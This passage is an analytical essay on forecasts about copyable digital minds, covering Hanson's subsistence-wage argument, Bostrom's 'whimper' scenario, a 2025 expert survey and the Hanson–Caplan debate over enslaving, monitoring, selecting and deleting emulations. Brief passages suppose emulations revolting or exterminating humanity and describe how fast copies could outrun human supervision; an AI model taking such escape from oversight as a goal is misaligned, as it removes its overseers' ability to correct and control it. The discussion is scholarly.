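Few people today who would make productive uploads would accept subsistence wages. Hanson acknowledged this in 1994 and said that copying would stop well before wages fell that low if people's values stayed the same. But he expected selection to change those values, because uploads willing to copy themselves at low wages would leave more copies, which would share their attitudes.

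He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If all those children survived, stayed in the group and had families of their own, its population would multiply by 4.5 each generation. A human generation takes decades, and the children may not share their parents' values. An upload's copies could start work as soon as a factory had built their computers, and they would begin with exactly the same values as the original.

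Hanson thought that selection would lead the uploads who invested best over the long run to dominate. An upload who made thousands of copies just for company would have many descendants at first, but they would earn too little to pay for more copies. The dominant uploads would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive, and many would think of a short-lived copy's end as something like forgetting a party.

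Bostrom developed a darker version in an appendix to his paper on existential risks. He calls the outcome a "whimper": an advanced civilization survives but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value. The argument has eleven links:

1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to humans, but this is a single case, seen through a selection effect, and it doesn't show that evolution generally leads to richer forms of life.
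2. Human evolution looks as if it has stopped only because it takes many generations.
3. It is slow because a human generation lasts at least about fifteen years.
4. Uploads and other machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also redesign themselves before competitors forced them to, so their evolution could be much faster.
5. The activities we value may not be the ones that pay best. Those who spend resources on unproductive "hobbies" would then be at a disadvantage.
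6. Losing the competition can mean holding a shrinking share of all wealth, or it can mean losing wealth in absolute terms and dying out.
7. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would lose only their share.
8. If property rights were less secure, the hobbyists might die out.
9. The only escape may be to steer evolution, for instance by taxing those who have no hobbies.
10. A society that did this would lose out to societies that didn't, so it may work only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level of organization. Bostrom calls this a singleton.
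11. A singleton could be a democratic world government, with great diversity inside it, or a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows whether one will form. Without one, valued ways of life survive only if they happen to be competitive.

A group can lose share of total wealth while growing much richer. Suppose hobbyists and pure workers start with equal wealth, which grows by 4% a year for the hobbyists and 5% for the workers. After a century the hobbyists are about 50 times richer than they were, but their share has fallen from 50% to 28%. After five centuries it is below 1%. Bostrom says that even this might count as a whimper if enough of the future's potential went to types we don't value, though the hobbyists themselves would be well off.

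Although Bostrom criticizes good-story bias, he calls his own argument "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". It has eleven links, but several aren't separate predictions. The one about losing wealth is a distinction, the two about property rights cover alternative cases, and hardly anyone would dispute that human generations are long. The outcome depends mainly on three things: fast reproduction, a mismatch between what is advantageous and what we value, and the failure of coordination. If these have chances of 80%, 50% and 50%, each given the ones before, the outcome has a 20% chance. By comparison, a reader wary of the conjunction fallacy who multiplied probabilities for all eleven links, at 80% each, would get about 9%.

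The mismatch is the weakest of the three. Bostrom says that the profitable activities of the future "may" differ from those we value, and he notes that play evolved because it was useful. Friendship and curiosity might be useful to uploads too. He doesn't estimate how likely they are to stop being useful, and no economic theory gives an estimate.

Bostrom's narrative leaves out most of what Cramer says a story needs. It has no characters or battles, and nobody intends the ending. But the way to escape the outcome is more dramatic. Bostrom thinks the process may be impossible to halt once it starts, so people may have to coordinate before anything has visibly gone wrong. Stories often make everything depend on one early decision like this. The resemblance is a reason to ask whether gradual corrections, such as modest taxes agreed between a few large powers, would fail, though it doesn't show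 that he is wrong.

### Digital minds of any kind

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the population argument to any digital minds that can copy themselves exactly. Manufacturers will keep building computers as long as each new one earns more than it costs to build. Changes in population that take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. If this growth continued until wages equalled the cost of running another mind, and natural resources became scarce, wages could fall too low to support humans or outdated digital minds.

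They add a problem that stories about poverty seldom consider. If poor minds can copy themselves, their need for help has practically no limit. In the model above, suppose a government pays every em 0.5 on top of its wage. Copying then continues until the wage falls to 0.5, when there are 40,000 times as many ems as at the start. The payment quadruples the population but leaves each em with as much to live on as before. To make anyone richer, the government would also have to limit copying.

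Shulman and Bostrom also expect rapid turnover. An operator could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version, so competition could favour huge numbers of very short lives. A count of the minds that exist at one moment would miss most of them. A computer that ran each mind for one day, for example, would host 365 in a year but only one at a time.

Shulman and Bostrom don't independently support Hanson's claim about wages, because they cite his work for it. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* also starts from copying but emphasizes growth. It imagines a machine for duplicating people and argues that the economy could double every year or even every month until it reached its limits. A digital person might make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem, and the copies could then retire to a pleasant virtual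 life, run at a slow, cheap speed. The copying is much the same as in Hanson's forecast, but the picture is cheerful because the piece concentrates on what the copies achieve rather than what they earn.

### What the experts expected in 2025

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind more narrowly than Hanson or Bostrom does, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. They asked how long after the first such mind it would take for digital minds' combined welfare capacity to match that of various numbers of humans.

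| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The medians are short. Each row represents a thousandfold increase over the one before, or about ten doublings. If the medians described a single path, the doubling time would be just over a month at first and six months by the end. The means are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or more.

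For these answers, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant gave only a 40% chance to any digital mind existing by then. As one commenter pointed out, if someone has created a digital mind that early, creating more is probably fairly easy. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

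Welfare capacity also differs from population, because a single mind with a far greater capacity than a human's could account for much of the total. The survey respondents weren't estimating wages, so the results don't show whether the minds would be poor.

The reasons participants gave are more useful than the medians. Several expected that by the time anyone could build one digital mind, there would be enough computers to run a great many. One calculation assumed that a digital mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as much as a human brain and the same figure Hanson had assumed in 1994. A trillion minds would then need 10²⁷ operations per second. If each mind needed a thousand times more, the same computers would support only a billion. Others thought energy might run short, governments might ban digital minds, or there might be little demand for systems that have experiences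 as well as abilities.

One reason for expecting slower growth was a "sci-fi penalty", the idea that people should consider a population equivalent to a billion or a trillion humans less likely because it sounds crazy. This resembles Bostrom's advice but may reverse it. Novelists rarely write about a trillion copies, so a participant who considers that outcome less likely because it sounds strange may be penalizing it for being missing from fiction.

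In a separate question about which kind of digital mind would come first, the median participant gave machine-learning systems a 50% chance and brain simulations 15%. If these estimates are right, the first large population of copies probably won't be simulations of a thousand brilliant humans.

### Dull result or dystopia?

Hanson presents low wages as a return to normal. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says that near-subsistence wages in effect applied to almost all animals that have ever lived, and to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. In his scenario, wages fall without anyone planning it, through many ordinary decisions to hire one more worker. This future is very boring by the standards of Cramer and the writing manual. Hanson told MIT IDE that his book has "no characters or plot".

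Yet the interviewer had just mentioned a reviewer who called it a "dystopian, hellish cyberworld". In another Econlib post, Caplan blames Hanson's "lurid language" for frightening readers, citing phrases about "sidelined" humans and a vast majority living at subsistence level. Caplan's plainer restatement of the forecast on Econlib is almost reassuring: humans will continue to consume well above subsistence, while far more numerous intelligent machines earn only enough to subsist.

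Overcrowding and poverty have also been good material for writers. Harry Harrison's novel *Make Room! Make Room!* (1966), later filmed as *Soylent Green*, is set in a starving, overpopulated New York. Caplan says Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory of population, which underlies such stories, has been a colossal failure for humans for centuries, though he thinks it could finally work for minds that can be copied like software. Readers who find Hanson's forecast plausible may do so partly because it resembles dystopias they know from fiction.

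The good-story test gives no clear answer here, because the forecast is dull if the reader focuses on the mechanism of copying and dramatic if she focuses on the large population it produces. She can do better by checking the support for each step separately.

| Step | Main support |
| --- | --- |
| People make copies while each earns more than it costs | Standard economic theory, given free entry |
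| Wages fall as copies multiply | Theory, if something other than labour is scarce |
| Wages end close to running costs | Theory, given close substitutes and no effective limit |
| The population reaches billions or trillions | Guesses about demand, hardware and energy |
| About 1,000 clans do most of the work | Judgement about how much variety employers need |
| Governments fail to limit copying | Political judgement |
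| The copies lead grim lives | Mostly a picture |

Fiction probably influences expectations most in the last row. "Subsistence" suggests hunger and cold because those went with it in the past. Hanson expects ems to live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger, pain or disease, since these would cost little compared with running a brain. One reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion objected that ems who cared about comfort would lose out to ems who cared only about their jobs. Either may be right. The wage model gives only the price of an em's labour, so it can't show whether the em enjoys its life.

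Hanson's 1994 essay also contains vivid images. He calculated that an upload running 260 times faster than a human might have a body 7 millimetres tall and glow "like Tinkerbell", and that billions of such uploads could live in one high-rise building. These details follow from his assumptions about hardware and may help readers grasp how cheap a copy could be, but his argument about wages doesn't depend on them.

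The failure to limit copying deserves more attention than the glowing bodies. Hanson argued in 1994 that a national ban would only delay uploads, because without a world government or strong international agreements some other country would develop them. In the model, a cap on copying works only if it binds nearly everyone who sells into the same market, since a single country outside it could keep copying until the wage reached 1. But governments that saw their citizens' wages disappearing would have an unusually strong reason to cooperate, and Hanson's forecast deliberately sets such efforts aside. Someone writing a dystopia has to set them aside too, because the story would end if a government acted in time.

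## Expectations about the exploitation of digital minds

Hanson's forecast covers the wage for an em's labour but not who would collect it. He told io9 that supply and demand can't show whether ems would be slaves or fully autonomous citizens. His colleague Bryan Caplan thinks most of them would be slaves, and the two economists argued about it on their blogs in the summer of 2016. Both appealed to television as well as to economics and history.

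### Caplan's five steps

In his first review of *The Age of Em*, on Econlib, Caplan asked why the ems' creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain or sudden death. Hanson had argued that employers hardly ever use pain today, so it probably isn't much use in advanced jobs. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. In July, after Hanson complained that he hadn't explained his reasoning, Caplan set it out in five steps:

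1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and people feel only mild empathy for other animals.
2. Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. If neither morality nor law stops them, they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be available.
3. Apart from morality and law, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do. This is especially true if owners can choose docile workers in advance.
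4. Owners of ems would know. They could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve. They could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing any less.
5. Human control would last. Treating ems better would cost more and more as their economy grew, and docile ems, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

He concluded that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doesn't regard this as a dystopia, because he doesn't think ems would be conscious. If he is right, ems would not suffer, and humans would be safe and extremely rich. In another post, on Econlib (2016), he wrote that claims about the welfare of AIs that only simulate feelings are nonsense. So two people could agree on how ems would live and work but disagree about whether that future would be good or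 terrible, because they disagree about whether ems would be conscious.

### Hanson's reply from history

Caplan wrote his list in reply to *The Future of Slavery*, an Overcoming Bias post in which Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery. Hanson says that a slave's owner holds the rights to control the slave's pain, actions and income. Some owners dictated every action and enforced their orders with pain, as on galleys and cotton plantations. Others let slaves decide many details of their work, seldom hurt them, and let them keep some of what they earned. This milder system was more common for domestic slaves, for slaves who could easily escape or sabotage the work, and for complex jobs that needed judgement or creativity. In southern American cities, slaves often paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their income.

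Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would usually be inefficient. In his view, an investor could get nearly as much from an em by lending it money, without the damage slavery does to motivation. He accepted that full control might be profitable in some niches of a large em economy. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he had already said that he wasn't ruling out slavery but saw no good reason to expect it for most ems.

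Some of Robin Hanson's history was wrong. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the share ranged from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. So slaves can be the majority of a society, though they usually haven't been.

A bigger problem is that some limits on past slavery wouldn't apply to ems. According to Hanson, most slaves were captives from wars, and their numbers usually dwindled until another war supplied more. Interest rates were generally too high for raising a slave child to be a good investment. The American South was an exception, with low interest rates, a long peace and a ban on importing slaves. But an em's owner could copy an adult worker at once. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill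 a whole slave sector. So the rarity of slavery in the past is weak evidence that it would be rare among ems.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised a different objection to the expectation that ems would be enslaved. The first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned would expect ems to count as human and be treated decently, or they would be killed against their will. He pictures high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. His argument makes it less likely that ems would start out as slaves, but it gives much less reason to think that later copies would be safe. Hanson himself told io9 that thieves might steal a copy and enslave it to compete with the original.

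A volunteer's consent may not cover the copies. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that the original had consented both to being copied and to becoming a copy, and compared this to going to sleep without asking tomorrow's self for permission to wake up. Another reader answered that the original could relax on a luxurious island while her copy worked as a drone. The comparison with sleep is weaker if the copy and the original are both awake and only one of them has to work.

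### Slavery at subsistence wages

Before his book came out, Hanson also told io9 that "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". Caplan's own lecture notes, posted on Econlib in 2012, explain why. Slaves and free workers sometimes did the same work for similar rates, so an owner who rented out a slave received about what a free worker earned but paid only for the slave's upkeep. Slave buyers were willing to pay for that difference. A commenter on the notes pointed out that if wages fell to the cost of upkeep, owners would make no profit and have no reason to keep slaves.

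With the cost of supervision included, the calculation is:

owner's gain = value of the worker's output − upkeep − cost of monitoring and enforcement

Suppose an em costs 1 to run and 0.02 to monitor, and works equally well whether free or enslaved. If its output is worth 20, the owner gains 18.98. If wages have fallen so far that its output is worth only 1.01, the owner loses 0.01 and would do better to leave it free.

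The result depends on the assumption that slavery doesn't change output. Barzel points out in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* that an owner decides how much a slave works and consumes, whereas free workers decide for themselves. If coercion raised the em's output by 5%, to about 1.06, the owner would gain about 0.04. Owners would then make more copies until competition lowered the price of em labour by about 4%, eliminating the gain. By then a free em would earn only 0.97, too little to pay for its hardware. If coercion reduced output by 5%, slavery would lose money even if monitoring cost nothing.

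Low wages therefore remove one motive for slavery, taking a productive worker's high pay. But they also make small differences in productivity decisive. A reader of Hanson's post noticed this and added that small differences could favour freedom too. If customers would pay even slightly more for goods made by free ems, or if slave owners faced a minor legal obstacle, slavery might not survive.

Hanson notes that in hard times people have also sold themselves or their children into slavery, since it was "better to be fed than dead". He expects ems to have a less desperate option, because a poor em could cut its costs by running more slowly.

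### The Twilight Zone and the bleeding robot

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to state Caplan's position in terms Caplan would accept. He said Caplan thought that sympathy had a huge influence on how people treat each other and that far more people would be slaves without it. Caplan mostly agreed in a reply on Econlib, but he expected people to treat ems worse than non-human mammals and more like characters in a video game. As evidence, he told readers to watch every episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which people change their attitude as soon as they learn someone who looks human is a machine inside. He added that science fiction is full of humans genetically engineered to be model slaves.

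A commenter called Kenny complained that this was at least the second time he had noticed Caplan using fiction as evidence. He answered with a short story about a robot, similar to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, that shrieks when hit and bleeds when punctured. The human in the story is racked with guilt after hurting it. Kenny thought his story was extremely weak evidence, about as weak as Caplan's.

A writer can have neighbours turn against a machine to create a chilling twist, or make the machine bleed to explore guilt. Collecting more stories of either kind would mainly show which plot writers found more useful.

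In a July 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also said that when the robots in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* act as if they can feel, people see them as creatures we should avoid hurting. If he meant the viewers, this is better evidence than Caplan's, because viewers' pity is a real reaction, while a character's pity is decided by a scriptwriter. It is still a poor guide to how people would treat ems. Viewers see a human actor's face and don't have to give anything up to feel pity. An em that does accounts in a data centre might never show its customers a face, and treating it well might make its services more expensive.

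### Sympathy in surveys

An evolutionary argument still supports Caplan's first step without the television episodes, and surveys provide some evidence for and against it. In the same 2017 post, Hanson discussed a 2007 survey in *Science* in which 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. One factor, which the researchers called "experience", explained 88% of the variation in capacities. It covered pain, fear, pleasure and consciousness, among others, and correlated at .85 with the desire to avoid harming a character. Hanson inferred that people place things on a fairly simple scale from less human to more human, and that articulate, expressive ems would rank high on it whatever they were made of. He offered to bet $10,000 that a larger survey with robots from television would confirm this.

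The survey doesn't really support Hanson on the last point. The researchers looked for patterns among mental capacities, so being made of silicon, which isn't one, couldn't have emerged as a factor. Only one of the 13 characters was a robot, and people gave it a low score for experience. Hanson may be right that they did so because they didn't think it could feel pain or pleasure, but Caplan could say that its being a robot was the reason they didn't think it could.

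More recent surveys ask about AI directly. National surveys of Americans in 2021 and 2023 collected 3,500 responses in all. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. According to the Sentience Institute, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted less support for legal rights than the public expressed in 2021. This counts slightly against Caplan, since people interested in the subject had also expected the public to be less sympathetic than it was.

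But people answering these questions were told to assume that the AI is sentient, and Caplan argues that most people wouldn't believe it is. The same forecasters overestimated the share of the public who thought artificial sentience was possible. So someone might sincerely support rights for sentient AI and still decide that a particular em isn't sentient.

Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* avoids this problem by asking about very advanced AI. In September 2025, 38% of 353 respondents said such AI should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, and 8% said it should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. Another 34% opposed legal rights for any AI, however capable, and 20% weren't sure. The margin of error is nearly 7 points. People who use AI for their mental health may also feel unusually warm towards it, so the whole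 population could be less willing to grant it rights.

Lawyers seem much less sympathetic, at least about existing law. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* argues that even sentient AI would lack basic protection under current legal systems. It cites a survey of over 500 professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6% thought that any AIs qualified. Voters and legislators could change the law if ems arrived.

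### From answers to conduct

Caplan thinks such answers would predict very little. In his 2017 Econlib reply to the bet, he wrote that even if people said in a survey that ems were as human as anyone else, this would be a "far" answer, about something remote and abstract. He pointed out that most people who say they endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. Hanson replied that Caplan had said elsewhere that surveys and votes weren't very different, so he should at least expect surveys to predict how people would vote.

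Both points could be correct. A person gives up almost nothing by casting one vote for a ban on em slavery, but may pay more every day by avoiding the products of enslaved ems. Surveys may therefore be a better guide to the laws people would support than to what they would buy. The kind of right also matters, because someone who favours "limited rights" for AI might protect it from torture without letting it quit its job, and Caplan's threats work only if ems can't quit.

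He offered a bet of his own that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job unilaterally, and that the United States wouldn't extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs. But he would also win if nobody ever built an em, which he considers by far the most likely outcome, so the bet is a poor test of how people would treat one.

A commenter on Caplan's post expected surveys to err in the opposite direction. The commenter thought many people might say that an em is only a program but treat it as a person after a short conversation. Experiments with existing machines have had mixed results. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, describes one study in which people judged abuse of a robot to be about as unacceptable as abuse of a human. Other researchers have found that people give machines less moral consideration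 than they give humans. The review also reports that people are more willing to consider an artificial entity's interests when it looks human, and when they are alone rather than in a group. Both findings suggest that people may be less willing to consider the interests of an em that runs on a rack of processors and works for a company.

Most of these studies measure only opinions. The experiments described earlier, in which people took advantage of cooperative machines, measured behavior, but the stakes were small and nobody mistook the machines for copied people. A closer test would offer people a cheap service from a digital worker that asks to stop and a more expensive one from a worker that doesn't, and measure how much extra they would pay.

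### Farm animals

Caplan's comparison with farm animals is stronger than his examples from television because it concerns how people really behave. It shows that people can object to cruelty and still pay for a system that causes great suffering. Most of them bear chickens no ill will, but they rarely see how the birds live, each purchase makes little difference, and the alternatives cost more or taste worse. People who use ems could be in a similar position.

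Ems would also have advantages that chickens lack. An em could describe its treatment, hire a lawyer or, as Kenny suggested, contact its local government representative. It would have the memories of a person with a family and friends, some of whom might still be alive. To ignore it, people would have to dismiss what it said about itself.

The comparison is even weaker as evidence about docility. Farmers have bred animals over many generations to be easy to handle, but animals can provide meat, milk and eggs without judgement or initiative. Hanson expects ems to do engineering and finance, and making them as passive as cattle might leave them unable to do those jobs, so Caplan needs evidence about human workers instead.

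### Monitoring and fear

Caplan's main example is the Soviet nuclear programme. In a June 2016 reply on Econlib, he argued that Stalin's leading scientists worked under threat of death, couldn't leave, and quickly produced a bomb. Hanson had pointed to the low productivity of Soviet and Nazi slave labour. Caplan agreed that it was low, but said the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, not to produce as much as possible.

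The example shows that frightened people can do difficult intellectual work, but not that fear made them do it better. The scientists may also have wanted status, cared about physics or worried about an American attack. By contrast, one of Caplan's commenters had employed a prisoner on work release who didn't dare disagree with him, because any complaint could send the man back to his cell. The man was more productive when he later worked there as a free employee.

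Caplan also argues more generally that an owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do will punish many of them pointlessly. If he threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, he would have to kill 90% of them. An owner of identical copies would have a far better standard, because he could compare each copy with the others.

This would work well for a job like sorting identical files. In less uniform work, if one copy solves a problem in two days and another takes a week on a different problem, the second copy isn't necessarily lazy. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, pointed out that speed makes supervision harder. If a human checks once a day on an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed, nearly three years pass for the em between checks. Its owner could appoint a fast em as overseer, but then somebody would have to supervise the overseer, who might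 sympathize with the workers.

Hanson and Caplan disagree about why some slaves were treated better than others. Hanson thinks owners had an incentive to treat slaves in complex jobs better, because harshness worked badly there. Caplan thinks owners felt sympathy for domestic slaves because they saw them every day, and used rewards with artisans because they couldn't tell how productive an artisan might be. The historical record fits both accounts. Most ems would have some protection if harshness itself damages complex work, but if slaves were protected by daily contact and their owners' ignorance of what they could produce, ems in a distant data centre with thousands of identical copies for comparison would have very little.

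### Selection for docility

Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Slave owners sent rebels to "breakers" for this reason, and choosing which brain to copy would be quicker than breaking a rebel. Hanson replies that docility would be a huge priority only if rebellions were frequent and damaging. In that case, the rebellions or the measures to prevent them would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers.

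In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asked Bryan Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were as robot-like as Caplan's theory required. Hanson later added that the world's best-paid actors, musicians, athletes and writers aren't especially docile, although audiences can choose from everyone alive. This is good evidence that docility and exceptional talent don't usually go together. But film studios put up with difficult stars because they can't get the same talent from anyone easier. The owner of an em, or emulated human mind, could try thousands of small adjustments to a talented mind and keep the version that complained least, as long as its work didn't suffer.

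In his reading on slavery, Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility. He did find that buyers in the American South valued artisan skills and a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away. This suggests that they cared about obedience but wanted more than that, though it doesn't show that owners would breed the personality out of their workers.

Selection might also produce workers who agree to their treatment. One reader asked Caplan why companies wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude. Hanson told io9 that some ems might offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. Owners wouldn't need to threaten such workers or monitor them closely, so this could happen even if Hanson is right about the costs of coercion. It would also make exploitation harder to recognize, because the workers would say, perhaps sincerely, that they were content.

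### The harms that make good scenes

Stories about exploited machines usually have a cruel owner and a victim whom the audience gets to know. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson discussed a television episode in which a company sells fans an emulation of a singer. He didn't mind the product but thought it crazy that the rest of the world stayed the same, because emulations cheap enough to sell as companions would be cheap enough to do every job. Writers have a good reason to leave the rest of the world unchanged, since viewers can care about one trapped singer more easily than about a billion emulated workers.

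Stories also tend to combine slavery with revolt, because the slavery makes the audience want the revolt. The two economists' forecasts separate slavery from revolt. Caplan expects ems to be docile and therefore safe. Hanson expects them to be more independent, and in a comment on an Econlib post (2016) about their October 2016 debate, he said he had meant to give at most a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. A forecaster who takes both the slavery and the revolt from a film should check that her reasons for expecting one don't undermine the other.

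Routine deletion is much harder to dramatize. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware time as a copy that does the same work and then ends. Hanson told io9 that this saving would make most em workers short-lived. A commenter on Caplan's first review imagined starting up an "Em Chef", asking for a recipe and switching it off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers become more useful as they learn about their customers and tools, which would give owners a reason to keep them running.

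People disagree about whether deletion would harm the copy. Hanson thinks many ems would treat it like forgetting a party. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) notes that some supporters of brain emulation believe every copy immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it would be death. On that view, an office that started and deleted 1,000 copies each working day would kill about 250,000 people a year. This could happen without anyone there being cruel, and the copies might all have agreed to it that morning.

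If fiction has shaped a reader's expectations, she will probably give too much weight to sadistic owners and too little to indifferent ones. Whether she overestimates exploitation as a whole depends on the size of the two errors. The invented figures below give the chance that each kind of treatment becomes the normal one for ems, with no overlap between them:

| Normal treatment | Reader's estimate | Right answer if indifference is common | Right answer if indifference is rare |
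| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate cruelty | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm through indifference | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Exploitation of either kind | 35% | 50% | 20% |

She makes the same mistake about cruelty in both cases, but her total is too low in the first and too high in the second. She can't work out which case she is in just from knowing that she has watched too many films about cruel owners. She needs evidence about the profits from coercion, the laws that voters would support, and whether a deleted copy loses anything.

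She could also make her estimate worse by correcting carelessly for drama. If she decides that sadistic owners are mainly found in films and lowers her estimate for cruelty to 10%, but leaves her estimate for indifference unchanged, her total falls to 15%. That is too low in both cases, and if indifference is common, it is much further from the right answer than her earlier total.
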